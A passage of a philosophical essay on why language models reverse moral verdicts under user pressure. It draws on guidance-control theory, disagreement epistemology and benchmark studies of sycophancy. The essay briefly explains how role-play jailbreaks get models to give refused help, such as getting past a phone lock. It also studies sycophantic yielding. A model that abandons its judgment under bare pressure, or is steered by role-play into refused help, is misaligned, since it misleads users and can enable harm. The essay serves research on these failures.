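# When language models reverse moral judgments under pressure: what it shows about responsiveness to reasons

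## Moral reversals and the control that responsibility requires

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually answer moral questions with a verdict and some reasons for it. A user who keeps objecting, pleads, or pastes in a prompt written to change the model's answer may get it to approve what it condemned a minute earlier, or to help with something it had refused. A *moral reversal* is a change from one moral verdict to an opposed one, or from refusing an act as wrong to doing it, after something new has entered the conversation.

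Interpreting these reversals depends partly on a theory that philosophers developed for people. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that moral responsibility requires *guidance control*, which consists largely in responsiveness to reasons. Roughly, a person has guidance control over an act when the process that produced it is their own and would have gone differently given good enough reason. Responsibility here means more than causing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, it requires that an agent bear the right relation to an action for others to hold the agent accountable. A young child can cause many things without bearing that relation to any of them. A language model causes text to appear on a screen, but it is much less clear whether it has anything like guidance control over that text.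 Reversals seem directly relevant to this question because we can ask what changed the model's verdict.

### One question, four continuations

Suppose a user asks a model whether it is wrong to read a partner's private messages. The model answers that it is, because the partner has not agreed to it. We can then vary what the user says next.

In one version, the user writes "you are wrong" and repeats it each time the model keeps to its answer. This is *bare disagreement*, a statement that the model is wrong with no new fact or argument. In another, the user describes their own distress, saying they have not slept for a week and feel sick with suspicion. In a third, the user tells the model to answer as a character without scruples. In the last, the user mentions for the first time that their partner, stuck at work, had called and asked them to check a message for an address.

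Suppose that in every version the model now answers that reading the messages is fine. The words on the screen are the same four times over, but the grounds for them are not. A *reason* is a consideration that bears on whether the verdict is right; a *non-reason* moves the verdict without bearing on it. The partner's request is plainly a reason. The act was wrong for want of consent, and the request supplies consent. (It supplies consent to look at one message. A model that went from "it is wrong" to "read whatever you like" would have gone further than the new fact allows.)

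"You are wrong" has no such bearing on privacy or consent. Disagreement can sometimes be evidence that one has reasoned badly, but that depends on who disagrees and how they reached their view, and the sentence alone gives no information about either.

The user's distress is harder to classify. On one view, it should be weighed against the partner's privacy, so enough distress would change the verdict. On another, it bears on related questions, such as how harshly to judge the user or how gently to reply. The second view seems more plausible, since a person's claim to privacy does not obviously shrink because someone else is miserable. But a moralist who weighs all welfare together will not accept that reasoning, so the case should stay marked as disputable.

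When the model plays the unscrupulous character, it may not have reversed its judgment at all. A villain's line in a novel is not the novelist's opinion, and a model that writes "read them all" in the villain's voice may have given no verdict of its own. But if the model had refused to tell the user how to get past the lock on the partner's phone, and the character then gives instructions that work, the model has reversed. The instructions open the phone regardless of the voice they are written in, so the model has done what it had refused to do.

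### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a very large network of numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training and normally don't change while people use the model. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The answer therefore depends on the weights, the text so far (including any instructions that the company running the chatbot has placed before the conversation), and usually a random draw among the likelier continuations. Many current models also write out pages of working or run searches before they answer, but the results are added to the text.

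So if the verdict on the private messages flips between the first answer and the second, the cause is either the added text or random sampling. A model can give different verdicts on the same question with nothing added, so we need to know how often the verdict flips without the user's pressure before we can attribute a reversal to it.

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, they adjust the network's weights so that it predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text in the same style, whether it is a sermon or a blackmail letter. The second stage, *post-training*, includes all later training and gives the model its conversational character and its refusals, such as declining to help with a break-in. Developers typically train the model on examples of good replies, then have people or another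 model compare pairs of replies, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more probable.

Training a model on people's preferences can also instil tendencies that nobody wanted. People who compare replies at least sometimes prefer the ones that agree with them, so rewarding the replies they prefer also rewards agreement. This is one common explanation of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to side with the user regardless of what is true or right. It would explain why a model drops its view of the messages when told "you are wrong" for the third time. The first stage of training may also contribute, since ordinary writing contains many examples of people backing down.

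A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks are possible because post-training mostly changes which replies are probable and leaves much of what the model learned in pretraining intact. A model that refuses to explain how to get past a phone's lock may still have the explanation in its weights. It has learned to refuse requests that look a certain way, so it may not refuse a request written in an unusual form, such as a scene in a play.

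The pattern of which additions to the prompt change which verdicts is a more useful guide to whether a model responds to reasons than the fact that it only continues text. The partner's request and "you are wrong" both reach the model as text and shift its probabilities in the same way. If that disqualified a change of verdict from being a response to a reason, it would disqualify every change, on grounds that have nothing to do with reversals. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is largely an attempt to say what pattern is good enough.

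### Guidance control

The theory starts from a distinction between two kinds of control, which Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, illustrates with a car. A driver turns the wheel to go right, and the car goes right. Unknown to the driver, the steering is broken, and any attempt to go elsewhere would have sent the car right in exactly the same manner. The driver guides the car but lacks regulative control, Fischer's term for control that involves real access to alternatives. Fischer holds that guidance is the control that responsibility requires. This makes the theory convenient for discussing language models. With random sampling turned off, a model with the same weights should give the same answer to the same text, so a theory that required a genuine power to do otherwise might rule out responsibility from the start.

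Todd and Tognazzini (2008) state the exact definition of guidance control in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. An agent has guidance control of an act if and only if the act comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is *moderately reasons-responsive*. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if and only if it is at least regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, and at least weakly reactive to reasons, which need not be moral.

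A *mechanism* is the process that actually produces the act. Fischer says he means little more by the word than "way". For example, a neurosurgeon might stand ready to stimulate a man's brain if he wavers from a certain choice, but never have to, because the man makes the choice by himself. The man acted from ordinary practical reasoning. If the surgeon had stepped in, a different mechanism would have been at work, so what would have happened then is no evidence about the man's actual mechanism. To test for responsiveness, one therefore holds the actual mechanism fixed and varies the reasons. Fischer relies on our intuitions about clear cases of "same mechanism" and "different mechanism", and he gives no rule for the unclear ones.

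It is unclear whether instructing the model to play the unscrupulous character changes its mechanism or only gives the same mechanism a new input. The model's weights are the same in all four continuations, which suggests a single mechanism, but this does not settle the question. A spiked drink leaves a person with much the same brain but changes how they come to act, and Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, counts spiked drinks, like hypnosis, among the causal routes that undermine responsibility.

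*Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise what reasons there are. A mechanism is regularly receptive if there are possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason, and if those scenarios form an understandable pattern. In Todd and Tognazzini's example, a person buys a concert ticket for $50 but would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. This shows some receptivity, but suppose the same buyer would not have seen $6 million as a sufficient reason. Without a story that makes sense of this, the buyer does not seem to grasp what a price is, and we should doubt that they are responsible even for the $50 purchase. In a passage of the 1998 book quoted by Coates and Swenson (2012) in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, a third party who understands the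 agent's values and beliefs judges whether the pattern makes sense. An eccentric pattern can therefore be understandable, such as that of a fan who would sell their house to hear one particular conductor.

Some of the reasons a person recognises must be moral. Someone who recognises prices and bad weather as reasons, but never sees that another person's pain counts against an act, fails this part of the test, however shrewd they are otherwise.

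In the private messages case, a model would resemble the ticket buyer if it treated the partner's consent as decisive when given by phone but irrelevant when left in a note. One right answer about consent shows little unless the model also rejects a sister's permission as a substitute for the partner's, or changes its answer when the partner has since withdrawn permission. Whether a model *recognises* anything, in the sense the theory intends for people, is a separate dispute, but the question would hardly arise if the model's answers lacked this much order.

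*Reactivity* is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choice and action. Here the theory demands much less. A mechanism is weakly reactive if, in at least one possible scenario where the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognises that reason, and does otherwise because of it. Coates and Swenson describe Marcia, who promised to fetch a friend from the airport but, in a bout of depression, did not get off the couch, even though she knew she had sufficient reason to go. Her depressed deliberation would plausibly have got her out of the flat if it had been on fire, or if someone credible had offered her $1 million to leave it for an hour, and either response would make the mechanism weakly reactive.

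This bar may look far too low, and critics have said so. Fischer and Ravizza set it there because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any. In *Replies* (2000), they apply this to a hard case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Fred's agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding, but he would have run from a raging fire. They accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying in, but say it doesn't follow that he is to blame, and they would not blame him. They want to distinguish Fred, whose urge is very strong, from someone whose urge is truly irresistible or whose brain another person is working like a puppet's. So someone can have guidance control even when blaming them would be unfair, and showing that a model had guidance control would not settle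 whether blaming it was fair.

The words "for that reason" matter in the definition because a model can refuse when there is sufficient reason to refuse without refusing because of that reason. Suppose a model refuses to help with the phone whenever the word "hack" appears and helps whenever it does not. In some of the scenarios where it refuses, there is sufficient reason to refuse, but the word triggers the refusal and would also trigger it in a harmless question about hacking back a hedge.

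The remaining condition is *ownership*, which requires that the reasoning be the agent's own. Fischer denies that a person has guidance control if they respond well to reasons because someone is secretly stimulating their brain or has hypnotised them. The reasoning becomes the agent's own when the agent takes responsibility for acting from that kind of mechanism. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, describes this as a gradual result of moral education. A child comes to believe that its choices and movements affect the world, and that other people may fairly react to it because of them. A girl who breaks her brother's toy and accepts that he has a right to be cross with her has begun to take responsibility in this sense. Fischer and Ravizza's contrasting example, as Williams reports it, is a serial killer who blames his crimes on "a monster inside". They also require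 that the beliefs rest on evidence in the right way, so that a manipulator cannot simply implant them.

Transcripts probably provide less evidence about ownership than about the other conditions. Models readily produce sentences such as "I take responsibility for that mistake", and developers can use post-training to make such sentences as frequent as they like. But Fischer is explicit that taking responsibility requires actually having the relevant beliefs, not just saying certain things. Even if post-training gave a model those beliefs, we would still have to decide whether the process was more like bringing up a child or more like the implanting that the evidence requirement is meant to exclude.

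### What a reversal may be

When a model first condemns reading private messages and then approves of it or helps with it, the model may be reacting to something that isn't a reason. For example, a user may say "you are wrong" three times, and the model changes its verdict although nothing relevant to it has changed. The reversal may also be weakness of will, where the model still judges the act wrong, in whatever sense it judges anything, but helps anyway. Or the user may have manipulated the model with a prompt that interfered so badly with its ordinary way of reaching an answer that the model is excused and the user is at fault.

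These readings locate the failure in different parts of the theory. A verdict that changes in response to things that aren't reasons casts doubt on receptivity, because what changes it no longer follows an intelligible pattern. Weakness of will presupposes that receptivity is intact and is instead a failure of reactivity. Guidance control requires only weak reactivity, meaning success in at least one possible case, so it is compatible with many such failures. Manipulation raises the question of whether the mechanism that produced the answer was the usual one, or the model's own. A single transcript will often fit more than one reading. If the unscrupulous character explains how to get past the phone's lock, the explanation reads the same whether the model still judged this wrong, stopped judging it wrong when the role-play began, or never had more than a habit of refusing requests that look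 a certain way.

A reversal may also be a proper response to a reason. If a model was told that the partner had called and asked the user to look, but still judged that looking was wrong, it would have missed the only relevant fact in the conversation.

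## When a user's disagreement is itself a reason

Experimenters who study reversals commonly have a scripted user object to a model's answer, and they count it as a failure if the model gives way. This assumes that disagreement alone gives the model no reason to change its answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), which studies models that yield to other models, treats agreement among these peers as carrying no information about the truth and counts only a correct derivation as evidence. Disagreement is indeed uninformative when a script objects whether or not the answer was right. But a model often can't distinguish a scripted objection from a real one, and outside experiments the people who object are sometimes right.

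Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a revision by the support available when the model makes it, even if the new answer later turns out to be false. Judging by the outcome would blame the model for ignoring information it never had. By their standard, a model that moves somewhat toward the user's view after being told "you are wrong" may be responding correctly, depending on how far it moves.

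### Evidence about the question and about the reasoning

A detective stays up all night with a case file and concludes that Lefty, not Righty, committed the crime. The detective then learns that people who skip a night's sleep reason badly. This is a reason to doubt the conclusion, but it is not evidence that Righty is guilty, and a colleague who read the file after a good night's sleep could ignore it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement* uses the case to illustrate *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about whether one's reasoning was sound. The file is *first-order evidence*, because it bears directly on who committed the crime.

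A user who says "You are wrong" can give the model both kinds of evidence without giving an argument. The statement is testimony from a moderately reliable source, so it bears on whether reading a partner's messages is wrong. It may also be a sign that the model made a mistake, perhaps by misreading the user's description of the case. Epistemologists often classify disagreement between equals as higher-order evidence. *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, by Chen and Worsnip, examines that classification.

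### Two diners and a bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people splitting a restaurant bill evenly. One works out in their head that each share is $43, and a friend gets $45. The two have done this for years, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is tired or drunk. Christensen finds it clear that each should now be less confident, and thinks they should give the two figures roughly equal credence. This is the *conciliatory* view, that one should move towards the opinion of a peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at judging such things. On the *steadfast* view, one may keep one's original opinion.

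The best argument for conciliation starts with what the friends would say before the meal. If asked who would more likely be wrong if they disagreed about the bill, each would say that both were equally likely to be. Each also knows that they would find their own calculation convincing. So when they do disagree, finding it convincing gives neither of them a new reason to prefer their own answer. Christensen concludes that we should assess a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), adds that someone who always sided with themselves, and counted each disagreement as the friend's mistake, would come to think they were better at arithmetic without ever having checked a bill.

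Thomas Kelly defends the steadfast view in a 2005 passage that Christensen quotes. He argues that if you and I disagree, then from my point of view you have misjudged the evidence, and this looks like a relevant difference between us. The argument is strongest when I have in fact added the bill correctly. The figures then support $43, however many people say $45. If we should both meet in the middle, then who added correctly makes no difference to what we should believe, which seems wrong. However, the friend who added badly can use the same argument with the same conviction. Kelly may well be right about what the evidence supports, but his argument does little to help a diner decide how much to pay.

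Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* lists other complaints about conciliation: that it makes people's beliefs shift with other people's opinions, that it leads to scepticism wherever disagreement is widespread, and that its defenders should abandon it when they meet a peer who firmly rejects it. Justin's *More hope for conciliationism* responds to people who have declared the view dead.

The weather-vane complaint sounds like a description of a sycophantic model, but Christensen's version mostly avoids it because he allows people to discount a dissenter on independent grounds. If the friend says each share is $450, more than the whole bill, they have evidently skipped a common-sense check far more reliable than mental arithmetic, so their answer gives little reason to revise one's own. A parent's certainty that their child is the best violinist in the school also counts for little, since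 parents tend to judge this badly. A user who has already read their partner's messages and would like to hear that this was fine is in roughly the parent's position.

### What one objection is worth

Users and models are rarely peers, so we need a way to weigh the judgments of unequal parties. Suppose a model is 80% confident that reading the messages is wrong, and is right 80% of the time when it is this confident. The user is right 60% of the time on such questions. For simplicity, assume only two verdicts are possible.

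The model's confidence of 80% amounts to odds of 4 to 1. A user who is right 60% of the time will disagree with a correct verdict 40% of the time and with an incorrect one 60% of the time. The objection is therefore two thirds as likely if the model is right as if it is wrong, so by Bayes's rule we multiply the odds by 2/3. This gives odds of 8 to 3, or a confidence of about 73%.

So the model should lower its confidence somewhat but keep its verdict. On these assumptions, one objection justifies a reversal only if the user's reliability exceeds the model's confidence, here 80%. An objection from a user who is right half the time should not change the model's confidence at all.

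If the user then repeats the objection, and would have done so whether or not it was correct, the model should stay at 73%. People who are right may persist a little more often. If 90% of them repeat themselves, compared with 80% of those who are wrong, the repetition multiplies the odds by 8/9 and lowers the model's confidence to 70%. But a model that treats every repetition as a new opinion will multiply the odds by two thirds each time.

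| Objections from one user | Confidence if only the first counts | Confidence if each counts as fresh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 73% | 54% |
| 4 | 73% | 44% |

The model reverses at the fourth objection, even though one person has just repeated the same objection. Its first concession was rational, but the later ones double-counted the same evidence. If four people had objected independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the model would have been correct to lower its confidence in its original judgment to 44%. An experiment that records only the final verdict won't show the difference between the first concession and the later ones.

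The factor of two thirds depends on assumptions that may easily fail. It assumes that, given which verdict is correct, the user is equally likely to err whether or not the model does. But models learn from human writing, so they may well make mistakes on the same questions people do. Suppose the user is right 65% of the time when the model is right and only 40% of the time when the model is wrong, which is still 60% overall. The objection then multiplies the odds by 7/8, and the model's confidence should fall only to about 78%. The factor also assumes that we know how reliable this user is on this kind of question. Someone who objects to every unwelcome verdict objects just as often to correct ones as to incorrect ones, so the model's confidence should stay at 80%.

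Some cases fall between pure repetition and a new opinion, such as when a user goes away, thinks the question through again and comes back with the same answer. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for these cases. When errors are normally distributed with the same variance and a correlation of ρ, k reports are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Four reports are worth one independent report if ρ is 1, 1.6 if ρ is 0.5, and four if ρ is 0.

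Their own experiment shows that a blanket rule against double counting can make models less accurate. They gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, with each report 65% reliable, and told the models to count each source only once. This rule is right when each source's three reports are copies. But when the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost perfectly and ended up further from the correct probability than without it. Models should therefore ignore a user's repetition of a claim unless the user has checked it again.

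### How models weigh a claim

Models seem to give more weight to disagreement from more reliable sources, as they should, but too much weight to disagreement from users. Shapira and colleagues gave four recent models multiple-choice questions along with a claim endorsing a wrong answer. The models adopted the claim more often when its source was described as more accurate. When a user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer chose the source's more often than the user's. But the models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give a user's word more weight than it deserves as evidence.

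*BASIL* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian framework for separating sycophantic shifts from rational ones, also reports robust evidence of sycophantic shifts across several models. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes earlier work in which repeating information from a low-credibility source could reverse a model's preference for institutional sources. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling models to consider credibility weakened the bias towards repeated claims in several families of models, but not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. However, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds signs that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources, so they are not simply counting sources.

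It may be hard to remove a model's excessive deference to users without also removing its proper response to their disagreement. In the comparison by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, and resisted even warranted revisions. In two smaller models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy. The models then yielded less to users, but they also accepted fewer correct corrections from reliable sources. A model that rarely yields to users may therefore be insensitive to evidence in general, so its firmness doesn't show that it responds well to reasons.

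### Whether moral disagreement counts for less

All of these experiments use questions with known answers. A user's disagreement is much harder to weigh on a moral question, partly because we have no way to establish a figure like the user's 60%. Christensen's diners can judge each other's reliability from years of splitting bills, but nobody has a comparable record for verdicts about privacy, because compiling one would require an agreed list of right answers. Scoring people by how often they agree with the majority would measure conformity instead. The model's own 80% has the same problem, so this is a reason to distrust the arithmetic, not to ignore the user. In the literature on peer disagreement, Christensen discusses a related concern from Peter van Inwagen that if we must yield to equally qualified opponents, we may end up with no convictions in philosophy or politics. Others extend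 this concern to morals.

Moral testimony also seems not to convey why a judgment is correct. People can rely on someone else for the time of a train without needing an explanation, but philosophers who distrust moral testimony hold that a moral judgment should come with some understanding of why it is correct. Suppose someone stops eating meat only because a wise friend said it was wrong. Their belief may be true, but they can't explain what makes it true or work out whether it also applies to oysters.

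This matters for guidance control because receptivity requires an agent to recognise reasons, some of them moral. A model that changes its verdict on the messages because a reliable user disagrees has evidence that it has missed a moral consideration, but it has not thereby recognised that consideration. The user's disagreement would not help it judge whether a sister's permission would do as well as the partner's.

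This suggests that a model should respond to a user's moral disagreement by reexamining the case, and adopt the user's verdict only if it finds a reason to. I think the disagreement still carries some weight, because people do learn that they have overlooked someone's interests by being told they are wrong, sometimes well before anyone explains why. When a user makes a claim about the facts of the case, such as what the partner asked for, the model should give it the ordinary weight of testimony.

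The factual experiments may also be a poor guide to how models yield on moral questions. Shapira and colleagues looked for a mechanism shared by deference to false claims and excessive validation of users' moral views, but found no consistent evidence of one.

### When the objection is mistaken

A credible critic might tell the model that its reasoning about the messages is unsound when it is actually sound. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) discusses a similar case, in which an agent correctly infers from a program's source code that the program has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but points to no particular error, and the warning is misleading in this case. The code is first-order evidence and the warning is higher-order evidence. Agolli sets out three positions on what the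 agent should believe.

On *defeat* views, the warning removes the justification that the code had provided, so the agent should give up its conclusion even though the conclusion is true and the inference was sound. Likewise, the model should stop holding that reading the messages is wrong. Defenders of these views worry that an agent who kept its conclusion could dismiss any warning by appealing to the very conclusion under suspicion. But defeat only requires the model to suspend judgment. It does not justify a reversal to "it is fine", because a critic who merely says that the model reasoned badly has given it no evidence for that verdict.

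On the *right-reason* view, which Agolli attributes to Michael Titelbaum, the model should keep its verdict and reject the criticism. Titelbaum holds that a reasoner cannot be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so if the lack of consent does support the verdict, any judgment to the contrary should be given up. This resembles Kelly's defence of the diner who added correctly, and it has the same drawback, since a model that had reasoned badly would also judge that it had reasoned correctly.

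On *level-splitting* views, the lack of consent can still justify the verdict while the warning justifies the model in thinking that its verdict is unjustified. The model would then be entitled to say, "Reading them is wrong, though I have good reason to think that I haven't shown it". This combination is called epistemic akrasia (hence Agolli's title), and many philosophers find it irrational, but level-splitters regard it as an honest report of evidence that supports both the verdict and the doubt about its justification.

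An agent that can't tell misleading warnings from accurate ones may want a single policy for all warnings. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, a leading level-splitter, argues that deferring to usually reliable warnings does better overall than ignoring them, even if the agent sometimes gives up a justified belief. In Agolli's numerical example, 1,000 conclusions receive a warning, of which 900 are ill-founded and 100 are well-founded. An agent gains one point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses one for keeping an ill-founded one, and gets nothing for giving a conclusion up. Always deferring therefore scores 0, while never deferring scores minus 800.

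The result depends heavily on the warnings being right nine times in ten. If the model is right 80% of the time and the user 60%, the user will object to 440 of every 1,000 answers, and the model will be right in 320 of those cases. Under Agolli's scoring, a model that keeps all 440 answers scores 200 points, and one that always gives way scores zero. The policy argument therefore supports deferring to an expert reviewer but keeping the original answer when an ordinary user says "you are wrong".

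Agolli's own contribution is to question whether an artificial agent has only these two policies. Suppose it has an internal signal that is present for 95% of its well-founded conclusions and 5% of its ill-founded ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 of the 100 well-founded ones and 45 of the 900 ill-founded ones, and scores 50. There is some evidence for a signal of roughly this kind. Agolli cites experiments by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues (2025) in which a model's confidence predicted whether it would change its answer after contrary advice, and above a sharp threshold it resisted. The models also gave contrary advice more weight than a Bayesian benchmark would. But confidence may track whether an answer is correct without tracking whether the reasoning was sound, and Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured a signal for soundness.

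### Sensitivity to an audience

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit (2015) give a different reason for letting other people's reactions count. They argue that people maintain their capacity to respond to reasons partly through sensitivity to how others address them, including when others blame them or expect an explanation. An audience may notice considerations that the person has missed. Someone about to open a partner's messages might imagine having to explain this to the partner, and only then realise that they never asked. Imagining the complaint helps them see why the act is wrong, although the complaint is not what makes it wrong. On this view, some sensitivity to an audience is part of the capacity that responsibility requires, so a model does not show a defect just by reconsidering when a user objects.

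Sensitivity to an audience in this sense may not be why models yield. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. A user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. At least on factual questions, then, the models seem to give too much weight to a claim in the prompt, largely regardless of who will react to the answer.

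A model can also respond to how a user addresses it without changing its verdict. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 models respond to user challenges. The models validated the user in 85% of responses and maintained their original claim in 65%, so at least half of the responses did both. This could be mere politeness, but a considerate person might also respond this way to someone who is upset and mistaken.

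McGeer and Pettit's view stops helping when a model changes its judgment because a user addressed it rather than because of a reason. The imagined complaint was useful because it drew attention to the partner's missing consent. If a model looks at the case again, finds nothing new and approves anyway, its sensitivity to the user hasn't helped it notice a reason. We could test for this by having two users present the same facts, with one insisting that reading the messages is fine and the other that it is wrong. A model that ends up agreeing with both is following the speaker. People can do this too, since friends who all read their partners' messages are unlikely to remind one another about consent. But someone who can still remember why consent mattered has a reason to resist such friends, whereas a model that yields to anyone will follow bad users as readily as good ones.

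## How models revise moral judgments when users disagree

Researchers can test how easily a model gives up a moral judgment by asking for a verdict, objecting to it without giving a reason, and asking again. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* with thirteen models that accept images as well as text. Each model received a picture and answered whether it showed something morally wrong. The user then disagreed, whatever the answer, and the model received the picture again and gave a second verdict with a one-line justification. Because the user had added no evidence, Rabby and colleagues counted every changed verdict as sycophancy.

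The test used 1,264 real-world images from the Moralise dataset and 600 synthetic images from MM-MoralBench. Eight open models, whose weights anyone can download, switched their judgments on average on 33.5% of the Moralise images and 42.9% of the MM-MoralBench images. Five proprietary models switched on 7.3% and 16.4%. Rates varied widely within both groups, however. The proprietary model Qwen-VL-Max switched on 47.8% of the MM-MoralBench images, and without it the proprietary average there would be 8.6%. Several of the open models were very small, and in some families the larger versions switched less. But the largest open model, InternVL3.5-38B, had the highest rate of all on Moralise, 65.6%.

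### Switching without siding with the user

A model that sides with the user should switch its verdict in both directions, because the user always objects. After the objection, Qwen2-VL-2B instead called 99.9% of the Moralise images morally wrong, including those it had already called wrong, where the user was now claiming the opposite. Its rate of 47.9% makes it look very sycophantic, but the objection seems to have made it give the same answer for almost every image, whichever side the user took.

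InternVL3.5-38B did something similar, abandoning about 82% of its "not wrong" verdicts on Moralise but only about 10% of its "wrong" ones. Most of the open models became stricter in this way, although GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-VL-32B became more lenient. Rabby and colleagues describe the move to a stricter verdict as a shift from "morally right" to "morally wrong", whether or not the stricter verdict was correct. Perhaps an objection makes some models more cautious, and the cautious answer to "is this wrong?" is usually yes. Those models would still be changing their verdicts without a reason, but they wouldn't be deferring to the user.

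GPT-4o had the lowest rate on Moralise, 2.5%, but this rate excludes cases where it gave no verdict. It gave none on 22% of the images at first and on 45% after the objection, so the objection had a considerable effect, mostly moving GPT-4o from a verdict to no verdict. On the defeat views described earlier, suspending judgment is the right response to a credible warning that one has reasoned badly. A bare objection from an unknown user is hardly that credible, but suspending judgment is at least a milder mistake than adopting the opposite verdict.

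The tone of the objection mattered too. Four models switched their judgments on between 6% and 41% of the Moralise images after a strong objection, but on at most 1.5% after a mere suggestion. The milder test used only 130 images, but its result makes it less likely that models switch merely because someone asks them twice, or because the second question requires a justification. Emphasis should count for very little, since people can be just as emphatic when they are wrong.

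### Holding out for five turns

Measuring how long a model resists pressure requires more than one objection. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations. They counted how many turns passed before a model first departed from the position it should maintain, and how often it changed sides. They tested 17 models and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

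In the debate part, the model receives a position to defend, for example that hydroelectricity is a sustainable way to meet the world's demand for energy. The user then says "I do not agree with your argument" four times, in the same words, and asks for the model's thoughts. OpenAI's o3-mini held out for 4.97 turns on average and GPT-4o for 4.67. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct managed 0.83 turns and changed sides 2.63 times per conversation, while the 72-billion-parameter version of the same model held out for 4.90 turns. (An average below one means that the small model often failed to defend the position in its first answer, before the user had disagreed with anything.)

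Hong and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, Llama-3.1-8B kept to its assigned side after one objection in 94% of the conversations where it had first taken that side. After post-training, it did so in 45%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figure fell from 71% to 15%. This fits the idea that rewarding agreeable replies teaches models to agree. But the difference almost disappears in Llama's 70-billion-parameter version, and Qwen's largest model kept to its side more often after post-training. The models without post-training also tended to repeat the same text from the second turn onwards, which may explain much of their consistency.

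These debates are weaker evidence about moral reversals than they may seem. Most of the topics concern energy, technology, health, education or business, and Hong and colleagues avoided questions that were too polarising. More importantly, the model is told which position to defend. If it gives way, it has failed to follow that instruction, but it may not have changed its own verdict. A neutral answer also counts as giving way, although it may be the most honest answer when reasonable people disagree.

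Another part of the benchmark is closer to morality. The user asks a question that assumes a stereotype about, for example, a religion or a profession. The user then defends the stereotype by describing a personal experience, saying that many others have had the same experience, citing a study or news story, and finally suggesting that the trait is innate. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, challenged the stereotype for 2.73 turns on average, and GPT-4o for 1.23. With scores this low, many models must have let the stereotype pass at or near the start, so they had no judgment to reverse. A study could also at least be a reason to revise a judgment, unlike a repeated "I do not agree", so a model that responds to a study has made a different mistake from one that gives in to repetition.

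Failing to challenge an assumption doesn't show that a model accepts it, either. In a third part, on factual errors hidden in questions, Hong and colleagues asked models directly about the false assumptions the models had not challenged. The models recognised between 51% and 75% of them as false.

### Measuring selectivity

A model that only repeated its assigned position would get a perfect score in the debates. To distinguish a model with good judgment from one that never revises, we need to measure its *selectivity*, which is whether it revises more often when there is a good reason to than when there is none.

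Rabby and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with the labels in the two image collections. On Moralise, InternVL3.5-38B gave up 61% of its correct verdicts and corrected 72% of its incorrect ones, so it was only slightly more likely to change a wrong verdict than a correct one. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro introduced few errors but also corrected few, which Rabby and colleagues describe as a trade-off between stability and correction. Qwen-VL-Max did better, giving up 17% of its correct verdicts and correcting 50% of its incorrect ones. Its accuracy still did not improve, because it started with about 990 correct verdicts and 275 incorrect or undecided ones, and so lost 168 correct verdicts and gained 137. When every verdict meets an objection, an accurate model has many more correct verdicts to lose than errors to fix, so it gains accuracy only if it corrects errors at a much higher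 rate than it gives up correct verdicts.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) study selectivity in a much larger experiment. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark with labelled examples from commonsense morality, deontology (the ethics of duty), justice and virtue ethics. Each model answered every question with and without a note in front of it. The notes claimed, with varying strength, that experts endorsed one of the options or that most respondents had chosen it. With 36 versions of each question, this came to 972,000 responses.

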